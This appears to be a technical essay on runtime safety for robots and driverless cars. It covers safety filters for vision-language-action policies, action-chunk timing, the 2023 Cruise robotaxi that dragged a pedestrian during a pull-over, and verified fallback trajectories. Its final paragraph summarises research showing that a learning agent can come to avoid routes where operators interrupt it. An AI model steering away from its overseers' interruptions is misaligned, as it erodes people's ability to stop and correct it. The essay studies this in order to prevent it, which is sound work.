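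The benchmark results are for policies without the filter. Any breach of a safety rule, at any time step, ends the run as a failure. π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of runs with stationary obstacles on a table and 62.7% with moving ones. When the obstacle was a human hand holding an object, it succeeded in 55.3% of runs with the hand stationary and 58.7% with it moving. π0 succeeded in at most 10.7% of runs in any of these four groups. With stationary table obstacles, π0.5 failed more often by hesitating until time ran out, getting stuck or going for the wrong object than by colliding, which happened in only 2.7% of runs.

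Training accounts for much of this low collision rate. Cui and colleagues had trained π0.5 on collision-free demonstrations in similar scenes, including scenes with moving obstacles. The model collided in 60.3% of runs when it was trained on demonstrations without obstacles, and it collided in 75.7% when it had no training on these tasks.

### Locating the obstacles at every step

A filter also has to distinguish the object the robot is supposed to touch from obstacles. Earlier filters used a separate vision-language model to identify the obstacles, which was so slow that they did it only once, at the start of a run. Park and colleagues instead use the VLA to identify the target object. The network contains many attention heads, components that weight parts of the image by relevance. One head in π0.5 consistently gave high weight to the object the policy was moving towards. Their filter,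 KNOWS, exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, it exempts nothing.

At the start of a run, KNOWS encloses the hand and each object in an ellipsoid. It then updates the objects' positions 20 times a second and corrects each command just before the robot executes it. The barrier function is the gap between the hand's ellipsoid and the obstacle's, and the hand stops if no command meets the barrier condition. The filter takes 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available per step.

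Park and colleagues tested KNOWS in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path, and added a level with moving obstacles. The policy was π0.5 with chunks of eight commands. For comparison, they ran a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. Averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, the results are:

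| | Collision, still obstacle | Task done without collision, still | Collision, moving obstacle | Task done without collision, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Position fixed at start | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

A filter that used the obstacle's old position was almost useless once the obstacle moved. KNOWS did about as well with moving obstacles as with still ones, though each obstacle moved for only 1.5 seconds and more slowly than the arm. Across moving and still obstacles, π0.5 completed about as many tasks with KNOWS as without it, or more.

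A collision rate of 27% is still high. The filter protects only the hand, so the elbow can hit things, and the camera software sometimes gets an object's size or position wrong. Park and colleagues also use a simplified barrier condition that does not strictly guarantee that the ellipsoids are apart. The rate is not comparable with the 2.7% in LIBERO-Safety, because π0.5 had trained there on collision-free demonstrations around obstacles.

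### When the obstacle moves halfway through

Suppose each filter runs with chunks of 20 commands, issued over one second, and the hand moves at 30 centimetres per second. The path is clear at the start. After half a second, when the hand has travelled 15 centimetres, someone puts a bottle in its path, 25 centimetres from where the hand started.

The chunk filter has already approved all 20 commands, and the hand reaches the bottle after 0.83 seconds, before the next check. With chunks of eight commands, the filter would check every 0.4 seconds, but the hand could still travel 12 centimetres between checks. The filter could avoid the collision only if it forecast the bottle's movement when correcting the chunk. Cui and colleagues say that their formula also covers moving obstacles, but they do not describe how to forecast the obstacles' movement. With a good forecast, for example of objects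 on a conveyor belt, the filter could plan a smooth detour early.

KNOWS would detect the bottle at its next update. The gap is 10 centimetres, of which 8 lie outside the 2-centimetre margin. With κ = 0.2, the hand may close a fifth of that distance, or 1.6 centimetres, in the next step, so the planned 1.5 is allowed. The limit then falls to 1.3 centimetres, then to 1.04, and continues to shrink as the hand approaches. If the hand slows down without steering around the bottle, it ends the chunk about 3 centimetres from it.

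Slowing down leaves the hand almost 8 centimetres short of its planned position, and the remaining commands do not correct for this. KNOWS passes gripper commands through unchanged, so if the chunk ends with "open", the gripper drops its load that far short of the intended spot.

KNOWS also treats each obstacle as stationary until the next update. A bottle sliding towards the hand at 50 centimetres per second covers 2.5 centimetres in that time, more than the margin. KNOWS updates the exempt object only when the policy issues a new chunk, so if the robot picks up a cup and turns towards a plate within one chunk, the filter may treat the plate as an obstacle until the next chunk begins.

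### Choosing when to look again

Other methods change how much of a chunk the robot executes. Robots tend to slow down between phases of a task, such as reaching and grasping, so PACE, by Nie and colleagues, ends the chunk at the first pronounced slow point in the predicted motion, and the policy then predicts a new one. If the chunk has no such point, the robot executes all of it. On 50 simulated tasks, π0.5's average success rate was 64.2% with PACE, compared with 57.8% for the best of three fixed horizons. On three real-robot tasks, success rose from 50.7% with full chunks to 70.4% with PACE.

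This rule is weak for avoiding obstacles because a long, fast movement may contain no slow point, so the robot can go longest without new information when its arm is moving fastest. PACE also chooses when to look again from the predicted chunk alone, so a person who steps in later cannot make the robot look sooner. By contrast, an agent that can interrupt its options reconsiders at every step.

Adaptive action chunking samples several candidate chunks and cuts the chunk short where they begin to diverge. In the belt experiments of Li and colleagues, it never outperformed the best fixed horizon. Sampling the candidates doubled the delay before the first command, from about 0.14 to 0.29 seconds. The candidates can also be similar even when the object is about to move away, because they all start from the same image.

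Yu and colleagues instead try to make long chunks more accurate. They found that errors cluster where the robot switches from one subskill to another, such as from grasping to lifting. Their method, reliable action-chunk extension (RACE), trains the network to predict when these switches will occur and uses the prediction to generate the commands. On a real arm, with 20 commands at a time, RACE succeeded in 66% of 50 trials and ordinary training in 48%. With five commands at a time, ordinary training succeeded in 36%, and the arm waited 2.1 seconds for commands per successful run, compared with 0.4 seconds for RACE.

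These experiments measured task success and did not count collisions. RACE may avoid some collisions by making fewer errors, but it also encourages the robot to act for longer without new information. Yu and colleagues warn that longer chunks give a robot fewer chances to react if a person enters the workspace. They recommend safety monitoring, collision checks and human supervision near people.

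### What force limits and emergency stops catch

One could object that the robot is never really blind, because a faster controller runs underneath the policy. In Li and colleagues' experiments, for instance, a control layer running 100 times a second limited sudden jumps in position. Many robot arms also limit their force and have an emergency stop.

These protections cover some hazards. The jump limit smooths a bad join between chunks. A force limit can stop an arm that is pressing against a table or a jammed drawer, and can make a collision with a person less harmful. The force limit can react within a small fraction of a second, long before the next chunk begins.

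But a force limit acts only after contact, and some harm takes very little force. A half-kilogram bottle with a base 7 centimetres wide tips over if something pushes it 20 centimetres above the table with a force of

0.5 × 9.81 × 3.5/20 ≈ 0.9 newtons,

assuming it does not slide first. A limit low enough to prevent this would also prevent the arm from lifting a 100-gram object. *LIBERO-Safety* accordingly has two kinds of physical rule. One limits the force of the gripper on delicate objects, and the other forbids any contact with certain obstacles. A force limit helps with the first kind but generally cannot enforce the second.

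Other violations, such as carrying a full cup over a keyboard or moving a knife close to someone's face, involve no contact. The forces on the arm stay normal throughout, and if the path is smooth, the jump limit doesn't change it.

An emergency stop can prevent such harm if something triggers it in time. If a person takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 centimetres before the stop is triggered. If the arm then brakes at 2 m/s², it travels about 6 centimetres more. An automatic trigger can be faster, but it needs a sensor that detects the hazard. A controller that reads only joint positions and forces has no information about where the bottle or the keyboard is, however often it runs.

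## The Cruise robotaxi, 2023: when the fallback manoeuvre does the harm

A robot that makes an emergency stop may end up in a dangerous place, so many systems have a fallback action that takes them somewhere safer. For a driverless car, this is usually a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over to the side of the road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

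The most detailed account is a technical analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and filed with California's utilities regulator. The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The driver of the Nissan fled.

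| Seconds from contact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper touches her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | braking |
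| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds to her resistance | moving |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault and begins to stop | moving |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

Most of these figures are consistent. Slowing from 18.6 mph to zero in 1.78 seconds takes an average deceleration of about 0.48 g, close to the 0.44 g that the car's accelerometers recorded. Exponent's view that the car might have hit the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision is harder to reconcile with its other findings. It calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided her completely, and that moment came about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, concludes that the car had time to stop. He adds that the car had predicted that the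 Nissan's and the pedestrian's paths could collide, but did not treat this as a danger.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software responded to a collision partly according to where the impact was. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but it pulled over after a side impact. To locate the impact, the software used its record of where nearby objects had been just before the collision. At that point, the lidar sensors it relied on could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software registered a side impact.

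After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage. It moved the car even though, by its own rules, the impact might have injured someone.

A second error kept the manoeuvre going. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the car's position and drove on to find another.

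The left side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The manoeuvre ended because the left rear wheel had turned a different amount from the other wheels, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Exponent calls the result an immediate stop, although it took three seconds. Koopman explains that this type of fault makes the car slow down gradually. Without the fault, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet or one full block, according to a law firm's report in the same filing.

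### The recall

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driverless systems. In the defect it describes, a car hits a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path, then pulls over when it should stay still. Cruise changed the software that detects collisions, and according to the report, a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. The report does not explain how the new software locates an impact or mention the map error.

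Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. A single accident is weak evidence of the true rate, but it makes the lower rate look optimistic.

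### The fallback as an action

The pull-over had all the parts of an option. It started on the false assumption that the impact was at the side, followed an unsafe course along the lane, and was due to end at a place the map marked as acceptable, a termination condition that relied on a wrong label. A boundary check that tested only whether the car had come to rest in the outermost lane would have passed at the end of the manoeuvre. It should also have passed before the manoeuvre began.

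Engineers call the intended end state of a fallback manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal. The definition also does not restrict how the vehicle reaches that state.

Koopman's position is that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. In contract terms, "nobody is under the car" is a precondition of the pull-over. It should also be an invariant that holds throughout the manoeuvre, since a person can be caught after the car starts moving. If the car has just hit something and cannot find it, it should treat the condition as false.

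Koopman also recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff before moving. Cruise's contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Waiting would have blocked a lane for longer, and he suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have led to a design that favoured moving quickly.

### When stopping is unsafe

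Freezing is safe only in some states, so a system that froze at every unexpected event would avoid a harmful pull-over but could still end up unsafe. An abort state is one in which the system can break off its action and remain safe. Whether a state qualifies depends on the fallback available there.

Suppose a car 5 metres long crosses a junction 20 metres wide at 10 metres per second. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop. If it starts braking with its front bumper between 10 metres before the junction and 15 metres into it, it stops at least partly in the path of crossing traffic. The car takes 2.5 seconds to cover that stretch, and during that time braking is a poor fallback and the car may do better to drive on and clear the junction. If a pedestrian is on the far side, both fallbacks may be unsafe, so the car needs to check for pedestrians there before it enters.

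If a robot arm freezes while pouring tea, the pot stays tilted and the tea keeps flowing. At 40 millilitres a second, a cup with room for 100 millilitres overflows after 2.5 seconds. To stop the flow, the arm has to tilt the pot back. If another 10 millilitres flow out while it does so, the last point at which it can abort without a spill is when the cup has 10 millilitres of room left.

Cutting power to a robot arm holding a heavy box can drop the box on someone, unless the gripper stays closed without power. But if the gripper has closed on a person's hand, staying closed does the harm. No single emergency response suits both cases, so the system has to detect what the gripper is holding.

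Braking can be a hazard on an open road too. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) summarises a later Cruise recall of 1,194 vehicles, whose software could make them brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

### A verified fallback at every step

An engineer can list the abort states of a simple action in advance, but in traffic they change from moment to moment, so the software has to find them while the car is moving. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff let a car carry out a planned motion only if it already has a checked fallback manoeuvre.

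An ordinary planner proposes a motion based on what other road users will most likely do. The verification software then computes everywhere they could legally go, and finds the last point on the proposed motion from which the car can still avoid all of those places. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that ends in an invariably safe state, where the car can stay safe indefinitely. The car may follow the proposed motion only up to that point, with the fail-safe trajectory attached.

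The escape point depends on the fallback. Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 12 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking limit of 4 m/s², it needs

12²/(2 × 4) + 12 × 0.3 = 21.6 metres

to stop. Moving 3.5 metres into the next lane at a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² takes

√(2 × 3.5/8) + 0.3 ≈ 1.24 seconds,

during which the car travels 14.8 metres. If the next lane is free, the car can therefore continue with its plan for almost 7 metres more before it has to act. These limits are the ones Pek and Althoff set for their test car.

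The safety argument is an induction over planning cycles. The car starts at a standstill, where its fallback is to stay put. Suppose that in some cycle it is executing a verified motion that ends in a fail-safe trajectory. If the software can verify a new motion with its own fail-safe trajectory, the car switches to it. Otherwise, the car continues the old motion, including its fail-safe ending. Either way, it has a verified trajectory for the next cycle, and therefore for every later one.

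Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW, using foam dummies and simulated road users, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one test, they replaced the ordinary planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and made the car swing from side to side. The BMW accelerated towards a foam car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just in front of the foam car.

They also applied the method to recordings of a human driver in dense city traffic. On the drive with the most interventions, the software verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations (98.36%) and would have intervened in the other 101. The published percentages imply that 47 of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front, and 54 were not. Most of the unjustified ones arose because the software did not account for who had right of way. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds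 and would have slowed the car by 30%. Because the analysis took place after the drives, it measures how often the method would intervene but not how many accidents it would prevent.

The proof assumes that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view and that other road users obey the law. The second assumption failed in San Francisco when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The first matters more for the pull-over, because Cruise's software had no record of a person under the car. A verifier using the same information would probably have approved the manoeuvre.

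Later work keeps the induction but changes what it covers. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds a driving system from separate behaviours and requires each to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its normal plan. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes driving actions, and other software accepts the first one it can verify while computing fail-safe solutions in parallel. On a motorway, such a solution may end with the car following traffic under a proven cruise controller instead of stopping in a fast lane. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) adds road users the car cannot yet see, such as those behind a parked van. Its fallback must be safe wherever they could have moved, but in practice the method uses traffic rules to limit those movements, so the guarantee may not cover someone who breaks the rules.

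### Allowing an action only if a backup can recover

A robot with a learned policy may have no planned trajectory to verify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a method that checks one learned action at a time. The software simulates the action, then simulates a backup policy from the resulting state. That state is recoverable if, within N steps and without a violation, the backup policy reaches a state where it can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If the state is recoverable, the robot may take the learned action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy.

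A state can be safe but not recoverable, for example when a car needs 10 metres to stop and has only 9. The backup therefore brakes before the robot enters such a state. The learned policy can take over again once the robot has slowed enough.

The induction resembles Pek and Althoff's. If the present state is recoverable, the learned action either leads to another recoverable state or is replaced by the backup. The backup leads to a recoverable state because the simulation has already shown that it reaches safety from the present state. A robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one.

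Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole while moving to the right. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was always safe and travelled farther than the shielded one. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost every state it visited was unsafe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. The learned policy has more freedom when the backup is better at recovering. With a backup that could only hold the pole steady near its balance point, the shielded cart was also safe but hardly moved.

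The theorem assumes that the robot's motion is known exactly and is not random, and that its sensors are accurate. Part of the cart's safety calculation used an approximation of its motion, so the formal guarantee does not strictly apply even to this test. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) handles motion that the agent has to learn, and accepts states from which the backup recovers with high probability. When the shield is active at every training step, the checks take up most of the training time.

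If a robot has to finish a chunk of 20 commands before it can switch to its backup, the software must first establish that all 20 steps are safe and that the backup can recover from the last one. The software can test one step at a time only if the robot can switch at any moment. A chunk that passes through states the backup can't recover from can still be acceptable, provided nothing unexpected happens before it ends.

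### What must survive an interruption

Even a safe interruption can cause trouble for the next action. Suppose someone reaches across the table while a robot is pouring 200 millilitres of tea, and the robot tilts the pot back after 120. If it had reserved the kettle or the table, it has to release them. The Remote Agent sometimes failed to release its locks. But the robot should keep whatever still protects people, such as a hold on the arm's movement while a hand is near.

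The robot also has to record the partial result. If the planner still lists the cup as empty, the robot will start again and pour another 200 millilitres. If it lists the cup as full, someone gets too little tea. Recording "120 millilitres poured" is better than undoing the action by pouring the tea back, which risks a spill. The record has to be in place even if a second interruption immediately follows the first.

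Finally, the robot still holds the pot, so it cannot start an action that needs an empty gripper. Either the fallback has to include putting the pot down, or the planner needs an action that can start while the robot is holding it.

In the San Francisco accident, the car was missing a record of the pedestrian. Koopman describes it as having in effect forgotten someone who had just been hit a few feet away. A stored fact such as "person struck, position unknown" could have blocked the pull-over until a sensor or a human had found her. Such a fact needs a rule for clearing it, as Mars Polar Lander's touchdown signal did, because a fact that never cleared would leave the car stranded.

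The record also has to cover the fallback manoeuvre. Three minutes after the accident, the car sent remote staff a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the pull-over. Cruise drafted its first statement to reporters before its communications staff knew of the dragging, so the statement said the car had stopped immediately. According to the law firm's report in Cruise's filing, staff kept repeating this claim the next day, after senior colleagues had learned it was wrong.

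### Learning from interrupted runs

Interruptions can also change what a learning agent comes to prefer, as Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for a route through a junction and 7 for a detour, but its operators stop it at the junction in half of the runs, and a stopped run earns nothing. Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, updates its estimates using the action the robot actually takes next, including a forced stop. It therefore values the junction route at about 5, and the robot learns to take the detour, which also avoids the operators. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action instead, so it still values the junction route at 10. Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions do not distort Q-learning's eventual policy if they leave the agent enough opportunity to explore, and that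 a small change gives Sarsa the same property. The result requires the learner to record the interruption as a change in its own action. If the robot records "drive forward" while a remote brake holds it still, Q-learning attributes the stop to the junction and learns to avoid the junction too.
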